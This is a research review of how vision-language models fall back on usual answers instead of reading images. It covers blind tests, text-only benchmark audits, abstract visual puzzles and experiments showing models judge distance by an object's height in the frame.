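Simplicity is only part of what makes a cue easy to learn. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish predictivity, which is how reliably a cue indicates the answer, from availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. In one test, each image contained a circle and a square whose colours were both cues to the class. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, relied too heavily on the colour of the larger shape, even when it was the less reliable cue. When two cues are correlated, the best possible classifier also uses the weaker one to some extent, so the team counted only reliance beyond that level as excessive.

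It is unclear how much adding data would help. Geirhos and colleagues say that it rarely removes shortcuts. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as compression, in which a complex rule takes more space to describe but leaves fewer exceptions to record. Suppose that a perfect rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe than a shortcut. If the shortcut fails on one example in ten, recording its exceptions takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the perfect rule gives a shorter total description after about 2,100 examples. If the shortcut fails on one in a thousand, this takes about 88,000 examples. More data can therefore displace a shortcut, but the rarer the counterexamples, the more data it takes.

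These experiments used classifiers with a single task, but a vision-language model learns from far more varied material. A caption that mentions a car hidden behind a van provides some training signal about occlusion, even if no one ever asks the model which vehicle is farther away. The theory therefore gives reasons to suspect a shortcut, but confirming one requires testing the model.

### How a good score hides a default

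Suppose that the usual answer is right on 90% of two-choice test items. A rule that never uses the picture then scores 90%. Now take a model that correctly reads the relevant fact on half of the items, chosen at random, and gives the usual answer on the rest. It scores

$$0.5 \times 100\% + 0.5 \times 90\% = 95\%.$$

If the usual answer is right on a share $r$ of the items, a model that reads the fact on a share $\lambda$ and gives the usual answer on the rest scores $\lambda + (1-\lambda)r$. On counter examples alone, where the usual answer is wrong, it scores $\lambda$.

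| Share of items on which the model reads the fact | Score when 90% of items are consistent | Score when 50% are consistent | Score on counter examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| 50% | 95% | 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the usual test, a model that never reads the fact scores ten percentage points lower than one that always reads it. The invented figure of 90% is realistic, since Min and colleagues found that the usual answer was right in about 88% of the clear cases among indoor distance questions.

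An average score of 95% is ambiguous. A model that always tries to read the picture and misreads one in twenty would score 95% on both consistent and counter examples. A model that reads half the pictures and gives the default answer for the rest would score 100% on consistent examples and 50% on counter examples. If one in ten test examples is a counter example, both models average 95%, but the second would be much more dangerous in a scene that breaks the pattern.

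Psychologists encountered this problem in animals much earlier. Geirhos and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats, which have poor colour vision, seemed to distinguish subtly different colours on the walls of a maze but were in fact smelling the paint. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers rule out a shortcut as an adequate explanation before crediting a model with a high-level ability.

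### Visual expectations from text

A model can form expectations about pictures before it has seen any. In Vankadaru and DuTell's example, a picture shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, and a model that expects a parrot may report a parrot instead. To find out whether such expectations reflect patterns in ordinary writing, they searched a collection of 2.6 trillion words and word-pieces, mostly web text. For each test sentence, they took the final words, typically four, and compared how often the expected answer and the pictured answer followed those words in the collection.

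These counts predicted which answers five models preferred when given no image, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.54. Adjusting for how common the answer words were in general lowered the correlations to 0.42 to 0.47. For the colours of objects, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.17, possibly because people seldom write down a colour that everyone knows. Because the collection was a stand-in for the models' actual training text, the correlations show that the models' expectations resemble those in web writing but do not trace them to particular documents.

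Han and colleagues compared single kinds of text and also varied the mixture. Some text describing the visible world was important for later visual performance, but the benefit soon levelled off. Text involving reasoning, such as code and mathematics, kept helping until it made up about three-quarters of the mixture. Across 105 models, scores on tasks that mostly require perception were largely independent of scores on tasks that mostly require reasoning. Perception depended more on the image encoder and the later training with pictures.

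Han and colleagues use "visual prior" to mean knowledge from text that helps with visual tasks, rather than a preference for one answer. In an experiment more relevant to defaults, they first trained a model on visual questions with the images withheld, then trained it as usual on the same sort of questions with images. The extra stage raised the model's average score on visual benchmarks from 38.6 to 39.6. Its score on knowledge questions rose from 29.0 to 31.3, while its score on reading text and charts fell from 23.6 to 22.6. Some of the gain may come from learning the question format, but the pattern suggests that the model also became better at answering from what it already knew. Han and colleagues advise against making this standard practice, because a model should point out that an image is missing instead of answering anyway.

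### Which abilities to suspect

Five conditions make a default more likely. First, the regularity is strong, so the usual answer gives a low loss. Second, the cue that triggers the default takes little computation to detect. For example, the model gets height in the frame almost directly, because the encoder adds a position code to every patch. Third, text could supply the answer, so the model may have learned to expect it before training on images begins. Fourth, counterexamples are rare in training. Fifth, the alternative takes a lot of computation, as when the model would have to find and count several parts or work out where the light comes from.

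Even a strong regularity can have many counterexamples. A rule that holds in 99% of a billion photographs fails in ten million of them. Those would be plenty to learn from if the accompanying text included the relevant fact, but it usually does not. A caption may be "a lamp in a living room", which leaves out that the lamp is nearer than the sofa below it. Whether the regularity becomes a default depends on how often training penalises the model for giving the usual answer.

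Applied to seven abilities, the conditions give these predictions:

| Ability | Default to expect | Conditions that favour it | Scene that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative distance | The higher object is farther away | Strong regularity outdoors and in; very cheap cue; captions rarely mention distance | A lamp hanging close to the camera, above a stool by the far wall |
| Uprightness | Things are the right way up | Gravity and photographers' habits make exceptions rare | A van lying on its side on a level road |
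| Relief from shading | A patch that is bright at the top bulges outwards | Light usually comes from above; finding the light source takes extra work | Dents in a wall, lit by a visible lamp on the floor |
| Counts of familiar parts | The usual number | Text gives the number; the alternative is to find and count every part | A dog with five legs, all in plain view |
| Presence of expected objects | The usual things are there and unusual things are not | Objects occur together in regular ways; both text and pictures teach the pattern | A bathroom without a sink, or a person standing on a motorway |
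| Left and right in anatomy | Organs are on their usual sides | Bodies share one layout; textbooks describe it; exceptions are very rare | A chest X-ray, with a legible side marker, of a person whose heart is on the right |
| "Keep going straight" | Carry on at the present speed and heading | Most moments of driving need no change; recognising a new hazard is costly | A straight, empty road with a collapsed section ahead |

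The conditions also imply that some abilities should be safe from defaults. A cup has no usual side of a plate, and text cannot supply one, so a model has to use the picture to tell whether the cup is on the left or right. The heart, however, has a usual side in the body. A model might therefore be reliable about left and right on a table but not in an X-ray.

The table also implies that results without a picture should differ between defaults. A model should still be able to give the usual number of legs or the usual side for the heart, but it should have no systematic answer about which of two arbitrary objects is farther away, because that default depends on which object is higher in the picture. A test without pictures could therefore miss the default for distance.

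The predictions describe tendencies, and the conditions are not weighted by importance. A developer who trained a model on many overturned vehicles might remove one default without affecting the others. A scene used to expose a default must also show the relevant fact clearly. If one of the dog's five legs is half hidden, "four" could be a reasonable answer.

### The objection that all vision relies on priors

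One could object that these defaults are not a fault. Human vision also resolves ambiguous images by favouring what is usual, so a default may be good inference that looks bad when an experimenter tests it on exceptions.

Corney and Lotto (2007), in *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?*, give this objection experimental support. The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on how much light falls on it and how much of that it reflects. If both are fractions of their maximum, the intensity is

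$$S = R \times I,$$

where $R$ is the reflectance of the surface and $I$ the illumination. An intensity of 0.7 could come from any surface with a reflectance between 0.7 and 1. An intensity of 0.2 leaves the whole range from 0.2 to 1 open.

Fifty small networks learned to estimate the reflectance of a surface at the centre of an artificial scene with uneven lighting. They became fairly accurate on new scenes, with a typical error of 0.17, but they also developed illusions that people have. Their estimates for a mid-grey patch were too light by 0.36 on the darkest background and too dark by 0.17 on the lightest. People show the same asymmetry, although nothing in the networks imitated human physiology. The errors came from the same learned statistics that made the networks accurate elsewhere.

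The objection is right that relying on priors is unavoidable and often rational, and it holds for the grey patch, where nothing in the image settles the answer. A red lamp in plain view is different because Bayes' rule gives the prior a fixed amount of influence, which strong enough evidence must outweigh. Even faint shadows can override people's assumption that light comes from above. If a model reports "green" however clearly the lamp is red, it gives the image evidence almost no weight, which Bayes' rule does not justify. Barua and colleagues estimate the weights from the models' behaviour and do not claim that models weigh evidence optimally.

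Even a model that weighs evidence perfectly can have a prior that does not fit the place where people use it. Suppose that one car in 10,000 is overturned in ordinary photographs, but one in five is overturned at the crash sites where a rescue robot works. The robot's camera gives evidence that is 1,000 times as likely if the car is overturned as if it is upright. Using the prior from photographs, the robot would calculate odds of ten to one that the car is upright, although the correct odds at a crash site are 250 to one that it is overturned.

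Rational action also depends on how bad each mistake would be. In the Bayesian decision theory that Colombo describes, an agent weights the loss from each action by the probability of each state of the world, and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. Suppose a light has a 1% chance of being red, an unnecessary stop has a loss of 1, and running a red light has a loss of 1,000. Driving on has an expected loss of 10 and stopping about 1, so the car should stop even though the light is probably green. A model that reports only "green" leaves out the 1% chance that should determine the car's action. Its training did not give that 1% special weight, because cross-entropy training penalises a wrong probability equally whether it concerns a traffic light or a banana.

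## Tests that withhold the picture or strip it of regularities

If a model can answer from what is usual, many of its answers should stay correct when the picture is removed. Researchers check this with a blind test, in which they ask a model the same questions with the pictures and without them (or with blank ones), then compare both scores with the score expected from guessing. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, trace the method to VQA, a 2015 collection of questions about images, whose makers also reported scores for systems that read only the questions. Researchers now run the same check on driving questions and on pictures that defy common sense.

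A blind score should be compared with the score for always giving the most frequent answer, as well as with random guessing. Random guessing among four options gives 25%, but correct answers are rarely spread evenly. In VSI-Bench, which contains 5,130 questions about videos of indoor spaces, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2", so a model could get most of them right by always answering "2".

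A high blind score shows that the questions can be answered without the pictures, but not that the model ignores pictures when it has them. For example, someone who knows that bananas are yellow would do well on a blind test about fruit, but would still notice if a picture showed a blue banana.

### Correct answers about missing pictures

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro with and without images on six benchmarks. The three general benchmarks were MMMU-Pro (academic questions from 30 subjects), Video-MMMU and Video-MME (both questions about videos). The three medical ones were VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert-level clinical questions). The prompts were the same in both conditions, so the models were still instructed to answer from an image when there was none.

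On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual scores. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones. These ratios look worse than they are, because they count lucky guesses as retained ability. VQA-RAD consists of yes-no questions. If a model scored 70% on it with pictures, a coin toss would "retain" 71% of that score. A fairer measure subtracts chance, $c$, from both the blind score, $B$, and the full score, $F$:

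$$\frac{B-c}{F-c}.$$

For GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, where $c$ is 25%, the retained share falls from 63% to 45%, which is still high for a test of visual understanding.

Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three models answered correctly without pictures on each of three benchmarks. The table shows these counts as percentages. They also made a "cleaned" version of each benchmark by removing every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without the picture.

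| Benchmark and model | Without pictures | With pictures | With pictures, cleaned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro: GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro: Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM: GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM: Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
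| MicroVQA: GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA: Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |

The paper's main claim is that, for every model on every benchmark, the score without pictures was higher than the further gain from adding them. By its own counts, this is false for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without pictures and gained 36.7 points with them, and scored 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM and gained 39.9 points.

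The cleaned versions are a better test of whether models use pictures. They keep only questions that every model got wrong from the text alone, so a model that ignored the pictures would do very badly. On MMMU-Pro all three models scored 67% or more, so they were clearly using the pictures. On MicroVQA they scored between 15% and 23%, and guessing among five options would give 20%. Either the models could not read these microscope images or they stayed with what the text suggested, and the scores don't show which.

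Cleaning removed about three-quarters of the questions from each benchmark, but chance accounts for part of this. Three models guessing independently would produce at least one correct answer on 49% of five-option questions and 58% of four-option questions.

The models also gave confident descriptions of images that nobody had supplied, which Asadi and colleagues call mirages. They wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, sent them without images, and had GPT-5 judge whether each reply admitted that something was missing or expressed doubt. On average, the models did neither more than 60% of the time. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised that rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. When asked about a nonexistent tissue slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle.

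Over 200 repetitions for each of five kinds of medical image, Gemini 3 Pro received no picture but diagnosed diseases far more often than it reported a normal result. The diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma. One might expect a model to describe a typical picture, which in medicine would usually be a healthy one. Photographer bias may explain the difference, since people seldom publish pictures of ordinary moles. The prompt stated that one image was attached, so the result applies best to cases where an upload fails and the software does not report it.

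### Telling the model to guess

Many benchmark designers look for questions that need no picture by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this procedure with a silent blind test, in which the image is removed without telling the model. They tested GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, changing only whether the prompt said the image had been removed and asked for a best guess with a reason. Adding this instruction lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher without the instruction in 23 subjects, lower in 5 and equal in 2.

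The questions were identical, so the text held at least as much usable information as the higher score indicates, and the model did not use all of it when openly guessing. A test designer who removes only the questions that a model can answer when told to guess will therefore leave in many that it can answer without the picture. Blind tests must also use the same wording with and without the picture, or the difference between the scores will mix the effect of the picture with that of the instruction.

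The reason the scores differ is less clear. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess, but also draws on patterns learned from similar questions when it proceeds as if the picture were there. Gemini 3 Pro's results offer some support, since its blind scores on the two medical benchmarks rose when the prompt named the dataset. But the added instruction also asked for a written reason, which could have changed the answers, and the team did not examine the models' internal workings. If the suggestion is right, a model's default may be strongest when nothing indicates that the picture is missing or unreadable.

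### Training a text-only model on the questions

A blind test measures what a model can already answer without the image, but some benchmarks contain further patterns that a model could learn through training. To test how well a model could score using such patterns, Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5, a 3-billion-parameter language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, without the X-rays themselves. On a private test set, it beat every leading vision-language model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

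The result shows that wording and answer patterns are enough for a top score on ReXVQA, so a top score cannot by itself be evidence of skill with X-rays. The result is weak evidence about the models and doctors that scored lower, because they had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source.

Most benchmarks come without a training set. Brown and colleagues therefore train on the test set itself. They divide the questions into five parts, train a text-only model on four of them with the correct answers, and test it on the fifth, rotating until every question has been in the tested part once. They then compare the score with that of the same model before training. The difference estimates what can be learned from the benchmark's own patterns, as opposed to general knowledge. With Qwen2-7B, it varied widely:

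| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (indoor space, video) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (spatial questions, photographs) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (chosen to require vision) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| Video-MME (general video) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (academic subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two spatial benchmarks, whose makers generated questions from templates, were the most exposed. In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books were the closer object in 60 of 64 cases and bookcases in none of 42. Bookcases usually stand against a wall, so this pattern probably comes partly from how real rooms are arranged. Training on MMMU's questions, by contrast, hardly helped, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the pictures, presumably from what it knew about the subjects.

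The audit also found problems that an ordinary blind test misses. Before training, the text-only model was near chance on MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. Training raised its scores by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench. The size of the gain depends on the setup, though. On CV-Bench, it varied between about 13 and 18 points from run to run.

Such patterns can lead developers to believe that a model has learned to see. Brown and colleagues trained the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's templates from other scenes. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 without them, so nearly all of the improvement was possible without visual input. When the team removed 54% of the benchmark's questions, choosing those with the most predictable answers, the trained model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and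 from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. The gap between the two grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it unchanged.

### Pictures with no usual answer

The opposite approach keeps the picture and removes regularities that could make one answer more common than the others. *TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, 2025) uses abstract patterns generated from random branching networks on a grid. The patterns fall into three classes that differ in topology, the properties that do not change under stretching and bending, such as whether a shape is in one piece and how many holes it has. Every picture comes with the same question and the same five options. Three of the options are each correct for 100 pictures, and the other two are never correct. A model that picks at random from all five scores 20%, and one that always picks the same valid option scores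 33.3%. Because the text never changes, it cannot indicate which option is correct for a given picture, so there is no need for a separate test without the pictures.

At the easiest level, the seven models scored between 12.0% (OpenAI's o3) and 33.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash). Each model chose the five letters in nearly the same proportions for all three classes of picture, so the pictures had almost no effect on the answers. With no scene to suggest a usual answer, the models favoured particular letters. Because o3 most often chose A, which is never correct, it scored below chance.

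Zhou and colleagues also report that the stronger reasoner in each model family scored lower, and suggest that reasoning in words may interfere with perception. The data support this poorly. If the answers hardly depend on the pictures, the scores mainly reflect which letters a model prefers, and the two Gemini models' scores differed by only eight pictures out of 300. The failure may also begin in the encoder. The easiest pictures measure 29 by 29 pixels, which would fill about four 16-by-16 patches unless software enlarges them first. There is no human score for comparison.

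A related test, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), compares newer models with people on 17 tasks. On the five pictures in the task of counting connected pieces, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 got none right, Gemini 3.1 Pro got one, and three people averaged 4.7. Across all tasks, GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models at 10.6%, while people scored 96.1%. Five pictures per task is a small sample, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to chance.

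Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) used more varied material for *BabyVision*. They started from children's textbooks and tests of visual development, collected similar pictures from the internet, and discarded those that needed reading or cultural knowledge. Two experts checked each of the resulting 388 questions. The tasks include following a tangled line to its end, finding the shadow that matches a figure and counting stacked blocks. General knowledge helps little with these tasks because, for example, a tangled line has no usual end.

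Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. In January 2026, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 34.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to 80 children from one school. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* gives approximate scores from the paper's chart of 40% for three-year-olds, 65% for six-year-olds and 45% for Gemini 3 Pro.

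These scores are already out of date. NVIDIA's model card for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, lists 85.7% on BabyVision. Kimi K3 could use Python, for instance to enlarge or measure parts of a picture, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the January scores. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) included BabyVision among 55 benchmarks in a September test of GPT-6 Astra. It gives no separate score for BabyVision, but Astra scored 86.1% on telling fine visual differences apart, compared with 96.5% for people and 77.0% for the next best model.

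Chen and colleagues blame the early failures on models turning pictures into words, which cannot capture the exact curve of an edge. *ResVision* (2026) points to a more mundane cause. It tests a different way of resizing pictures and inspecting parts of them, and averages the results over four models:

| Kind of BabyVision task | Adults | Models answering directly | Models using ResVision |
|---|---|---|---|
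| Telling fine differences apart | 92.3% | 42.3% | 78.1% |
| Recognising patterns | 97.8% | 64.1% | 90.4% |
| Judging spatial structure | 94.7% | 39.7% | 68.1% |
| Following lines and paths | 94.6% | 40.0% | 50.7% |

Lost detail therefore explains much of the models' trouble with fine differences. Line tracing improved far less, which suggests that the models lack a reliable procedure for following a line even when it is clear.

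### Where the two designs agree

Blind tests and abstract puzzles both show that a good score on an ordinary benchmark can exaggerate how well a model reads pictures. Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.0% on MMMU-Pro, but it could reach 44.6% without the pictures, and it scored only 49.7% on puzzles where knowledge is of little use. Both kinds of test also show that models use pictures to some extent. In the comparison by Asadi and colleagues, scores were higher with pictures than without, and several models did far better on BabyVision than the fixed letter preferences found in TopoPerception would suggest.

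Blind tests identify questions that have a usual answer, but they do not test whether a model still gives that answer when a picture contradicts it. The puzzles measure visual skill on questions that have no usual answer. A model could trace every line in BabyVision correctly and still misreport a red traffic light as green because the cars are moving. Progress on BabyVision since January is therefore good evidence that models perceive better, but weak evidence that they rely less on defaults.

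Both designs also miss defaults that depend on a cue in the picture, such as judging the higher object to be farther away. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that text-only probes cannot detect these defaults, and abstract patterns have no ground stretching towards a horizon to trigger the rule.

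## Experiments on distance and height in the picture

To test whether a model judges distance by height in the frame, researchers move an object up or down while keeping its distance the same, or collect photographs in which height is a misleading cue to distance.

### The geometry of the cue

Suppose that a level camera stands at height $H$ above flat ground. Its focal length $f$, measured in pixels, expresses how strongly it magnifies. A point on the ground at distance $Z$ lies $H$ below the level of the camera and appears $y$ pixels below the horizon. The triangle in the scene and the triangle inside the camera have the same shape, so $y/f = H/Z$ and

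$$Z = \frac{fH}{y}.$$

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.5 metres above the ground, a point 150 pixels below the horizon is 10 metres away, and a point 50 pixels below it is 30 metres away. Precision falls quickly with distance. A one-pixel error changes the distance estimate by about 7 centimetres at 10 metres and by about 60 centimetres at 30 metres.

The equation measures $y$ from the horizon, so a viewer has to know where the horizon is. Tilting this camera by one degree shifts the whole picture by about 17.5 pixels. If the camera tilts up, the point at 30 metres moves down to 67.5 pixels below the horizon's old position, and a viewer who does not correct for the tilt will place it at 22 metres. If the camera tilts down, the point is only 32.5 pixels below the old position, and the estimate becomes 46 metres. A car's nose dips by something on the order of one degree when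 it brakes.

The object must also stand on the ground. A vase on a shelf 1.2 metres high and 3 metres away is 0.3 metres below camera height, so it appears 100 pixels below the horizon. A rug 6 metres away appears 250 pixels below the horizon. The vase is nearer but higher in the frame, and the equation would wrongly place it at 15 metres. The order reverses above camera height, where the farther of two ceiling lamps appears lower.

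### A depth network that ignored size

The first detailed experiments on this cue in a neural network predate today's vision-language models. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) examines MonoDepth, a network that estimates the distance of every pixel in a single image. MonoDepth was trained on KITTI, a set of images from a camera mounted on a car. It could in principle have judged distance by size, since cars are all roughly the same size and look smaller farther away.

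The researchers cut cars out of some KITTI images and pasted them into others, as though each car had moved to up to three times its original distance. When they changed both the car's size and its height in the frame, MonoDepth estimated the new distance well. When they changed only the height, it slightly overestimated the distance and its estimates varied more. When they changed only the size, keeping the wheels at the same place in the frame, the estimated distance stayed the same even for a car shrunk to a third of its original size.

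Van Dijk and de Croon also tested whether the network corrected for tilt, by comparing the true horizon with the one implied by its distance estimates. A slope of 1 between the two would mean full correction, and a slope of 0 would mean none. The slope was 0.60 for the small tilts present in KITTI. The researchers also cropped images to simulate larger tilts, of up to two or three degrees, and for these the slope was 0.71. A viewer who corrected 71% of the one-degree tilt in the example above would still have an error of about 5 pixels, and would place the point at 27 or 33 metres instead of 30.

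They then pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road. MonoDepth's output showed flat road where they stood. The network did detect a plain black triangle, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain why it missed them. It needed a strong edge where the object met the ground. Cars in KITTI nearly always have a dark shadow underneath, and when the researchers painted a similar shadow under the fridge and the dog, MonoDepth detected both, though it cut the fridge off at the line between its two doors. These results concern one network trained on one set of images, but they clearly show that a network can score well on ordinary roads using a method that could miss an obstacle entirely.

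### Broader tests of depth

Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024) later covered more models and more cues in *DepthCues*. They trained small probes on the outputs of 20 pretrained vision models, including some of the kinds used as image encoders. For height in the picture, the probe had to find the horizon line in photographs rotated by up to 30 degrees. The other five tasks covered shadows, occlusion, perspective, size and the way texture grows finer with distance. Newer and larger models generally did better, and models that did well on these tasks also estimated depth well, but none excelled at all six. If a probe can find the horizon from a model's output, that output contains the information needed to correct for tilt, but the test does not show that a language model attached to the vision model would make the correction.

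Complete vision-language models did worse. *Understanding Depth and Height Perception in Large Visual-Language Models* (2024) introduced a set of tests called GeoMeter and reported that 18 models handled shape and size well but struggled with the depth and height of objects. GeoMeter's images contain several cues at once, so we can't tell from a wrong answer which cue a model followed or missed.

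Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2026), in *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs*, tested cues to distance separately. Each scene contains five objects of the same kind, one of which is either larger and farther away or smaller and nearer. From one camera position, the differences in size and distance cancel, so all five look alike. The team then added one or two of nine cues, for instance by raising the camera so that the distant object appeared higher. Twelve models, mostly small or older ones, had to classify the odd object as closer or farther. They scored between 47% and 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was higher when the picture included differences in height or relative size. A shadow or an overlap alone evidently helped little. In a preliminary trial, the models almost always chose "not sure" when that option was available, so the final test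 forced a choice, which may make their answers look more certain than they are.

### Sorting photographs by the rule

To find out how often height misleads a model in ordinary photographs, Min and colleagues compared accuracy on consistent and counter examples in two benchmarks. In EmbSpatial-Bench, 80.9% of the distance questions were consistent and 10.7% were counter examples. In the part of CV-Bench on three-dimensional scenes, the shares were 60.5% and 10.8%. The remaining questions were in neither group because the two heights differed by less than 5% of the image.

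Every model tested did better on the consistent examples. On CV-Bench, for example, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 75.5% of them correctly, compared with 55.4% of the counter examples. Always choosing the higher object as the farther one would be correct in 85% of CV-Bench's clear cases, more than either Qwen2.5-VL-3B or NVILA-Lite-2B achieved. These small models therefore favoured this rule but did not always apply it. In a related model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Cui and colleagues found that use of the rule on CV-Bench depended on the code for each patch's vertical position, but they did not find this on EmbSpatial-Bench.

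### A tunnel without a preferred direction

Photographs cannot show whether height itself is responsible, because a change in height usually comes with changes in size, overlap and background. Min and colleagues therefore built SpatialTunnel, a computer-generated corridor two metres wide and two metres high. The camera points straight down the middle, and objects can sit on the floor, the walls or the ceiling. The farther of two objects appears higher in the picture when both are on the floor and lower when both are on the ceiling, so height does not predict distance over the whole tunnel.

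Each picture contains two coloured spheres or cubes at fixed distances. The team moved each object through 16 positions around the tunnel, which gives 256 combinations, and rendered every combination 12 times with different colours, shapes, sizes and lighting. For each of the 3,072 pictures, they asked the model four questions, such as whether the red cube was closer to the camera than the blue sphere. They varied the order of the objects and the choice between "closer" and "farther" so that a preference for "yes" would not raise the score. The score is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer when only "yes" and "no" are considered.

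People can adapt to such a scene. Van Dijk and de Croon cite an experiment from 1966 in which viewers judged lower objects to be farther away when the background looked like a ceiling. Most of the models did not adapt fully:

| Model | EmbSpatial photographs (%): consistent / counter | CV-Bench photographs (%): consistent / counter | Tunnel: consistent / counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25 | 50 | 0.500 |
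| NVILA-Lite-2B | 49.0 / 27.1 | 74.4 / 40.0 | 0.504 / 0.471 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.7 / 32.6 | 75.5 / 55.4 | 0.776 / 0.360 |
| Molmo-7B | 63.5 / 34.9 | 93.1 / 75.4 | 0.565 / 0.487 |
| RoboRefer-2B | 87.0 / 59.7 | 98.9 / 95.4 | 0.816 / 0.770 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.3 / 41.7 | 98.1 / 90.8 | 0.948 / 0.880 |

The clearest case is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which favoured the wrong answer on counter examples in the tunnel, where there is no other visual reason to link height with distance.

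Min and colleagues also tested commercial models in the tunnel, scoring the models' final answers because they had no access to the probabilities. GPT-5.2 in its default setting was right on 67.3% of consistent and 55.2% of counter examples. With reasoning switched on, the figures rose to 98.0% and 92.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.5% and 93.3%, so it showed no tendency to follow the rule. GPT-5.2 can thus judge these distances well, but it did so only when it reasoned before answering.

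### More data and larger models

The natural remedy is more training on spatial questions. Min and colleagues combined five existing collections of such questions and trained three models on samples of 80,000 to 2 million. The table gives the percentage of EmbSpatial questions that each answered correctly, with consistent examples first:

| Extra training examples | Molmo-7B | NVILA-Lite-2B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
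|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 / 34.9 | 49.0 / 27.1 | 54.7 / 32.6 |
| 80,000 | 60.6 / 29.5 | 57.7 / 15.5 | 50.6 / 30.2 |
| 400,000 | 62.7 / 27.1 | 61.1 / 34.1 | 52.6 / 27.1 |
| 800,000 | 65.2 / 34.1 | 63.2 / 38.8 | 55.8 / 26.4 |
| 2 million | 65.3 / 39.5 | 60.7 / 41.1 | 60.9 / 24.0 |

According to the paper's summary, the bias intensifies as training data grows. On these photographs, that was true only of Qwen2.5-VL-3B at 2 million examples. Its gap grew from 22 to 37 points as it improved on consistent examples and got worse on counter examples. This result rests on few questions, since the fall in accuracy on counter examples, from 32.6% to 24.0%, amounts to 11 of 129. The other two models' gaps shrank slightly.

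After 80,000 examples, NVILA-Lite-2B had improved on consistent questions but fallen to 15.5% on counter examples, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With more data, its counter accuracy rose above the starting level. One would expect this pattern if a model learns the easier cue first and learns to use other evidence only after many more examples, but a single series of training runs cannot confirm this explanation.

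The gap alone can also be misleading, because it can grow even as the model improves. In the tunnel, NVILA-Lite-2B's gap grew from 0.03 to 0.13 after training on 2 million examples, while its score on counter examples rose from 0.47 to 0.75. Min and colleagues also tested Molmo-7B with the distances fixed and the sizes of the two objects varied. Training on 2 million examples made it better at judging distance but also more easily misled by size. Its average score rose from 0.59 to 0.80, but after training it scored 0.89 when the farther object was at its smallest and 0.64 when it was at its largest.

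RoboRefer-2B started from the same model as NVILA-Lite-2B and trained on more than 20 million examples, some with measured depth. It did best on the EmbSpatial counter examples, at 59.7%, but still had a gap of 27 points. The amount and the kind of training both changed, so it is unclear which helped.

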